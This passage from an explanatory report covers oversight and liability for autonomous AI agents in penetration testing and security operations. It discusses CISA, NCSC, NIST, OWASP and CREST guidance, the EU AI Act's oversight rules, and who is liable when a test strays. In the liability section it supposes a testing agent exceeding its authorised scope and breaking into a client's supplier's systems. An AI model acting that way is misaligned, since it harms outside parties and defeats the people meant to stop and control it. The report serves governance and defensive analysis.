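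Several advocates of faster defence accept limits of this kind. In *Security teams can give AI more room to act*, Gibson (2026) supports giving AI that freedom only with built-in limits. Microsoft's *Autonomous AI Cyberattacks* (2026) calls for "governed" defence by agents. The security company Tenex told SiliconANGLE's *AI security operations gain ground with Tenex* (2026) that its agents review every alert and that human oversight is central to its service. Both companies sell such products, so they benefit from more automation and from reassuring customers.

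### Official guidance and industry standards

The six agencies' guidance, announced on 1 May by the US cybersecurity agency CISA (2026), is not legally binding. The agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Taken literally, this would rule out most penetration testing by agents and much threat hunting, since security logs are full of sensitive information. But the agencies also explain how to control high-impact actions, so they evidently expect some organisations to go further. In an article carried by New Business, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, one of the six, advises organisations to start small and plan for loss of control.

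The US standards institute NIST is at an earlier stage. In February 2026 it launched a programme to develop standards for agents, according to SiliconANGLE's *NIST launches AI Agent Standards Initiative as autonomous AI moves into production* (2026). The law firm Pillsbury describes a related NIST paper on how to identify agents and control what they may do.

OWASP's standard is the most specific to penetration testing. The project's page, *APTS*, lists 173 requirements in three tiers. The 72 in the first tier are meant to ensure that a product stays in scope, stops immediately on command and keeps an audit trail. The April 2026 text is only version 0.1.0. A vendor can assess its own product, so a client should ask who did the assessment.

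CREST, an industry body for security testing, offers independent assessment through an optional AI module that it added to its accreditation in July 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *CREST Onboards First Cohort for AI-Enabled Pentesting Accreditation* lists the first ten companies to pass. Few testers may need the strictest rules yet, since only 9% of organisations in CREST's research used autonomous agents, compared with 47% that used AI for reporting and 44% for scanning.

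The EU AI Act is binding, but its human oversight rules apply only to systems it classes as high-risk. People must be able to understand such a system's limits, override its output and stop it. According to the Act's introductory text, components used solely for cybersecurity do not count as safety components of critical infrastructure, so many SOC agents probably fall outside these rules. The rules might still cover an agent that evaluates employees' behaviour, for example to find insiders who steal data.

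### Who is liable when a test strays?

Nobody can sue or prosecute an agent, so liability falls on the people and companies behind it. Courts have not settled how to divide that liability, and the division will vary by country and contract.

A client can give permission only for systems it controls. If a testing agent breaks into the systems of the client's supplier, the contract between client and tester does not bind the supplier. The supplier could seek damages from the testing company, which ran the agent, and perhaps from the client if the client provided the wrong addresses. The contract may then settle how those two share the cost. Either might also blame the maker of the model or scaffold, but licence terms often limit such claims. The six agencies warn that when several agents contribute to an action, it can be hard to trace which one caused an error.

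Criminal liability depends largely on what a person knew and intended. The main US hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, covers intentional access without authorisation. Under the UK's Computer Misuse Act, the person must know that the access is unauthorised. A tester who set clear limits and had no reason to expect the agent to exceed them may therefore have a defence. Someone who saw a warning that the agent had exceeded its limits and let it continue would be in a much weaker position. Either side could use the records kept for oversight as evidence.

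Stanford's testers worked under a university policy that protected people who followed its rules, but the university could not give permission on behalf of its suppliers. The arrests at the Iowa courthouse show that one body's authorisation may not be enough. Testers should get written permission from everyone who controls a target, including any cloud company whose terms require it. The contract should also state who can stop the agent at any hour, who tells outsiders if the agent enters their systems, and who pays for any damage.
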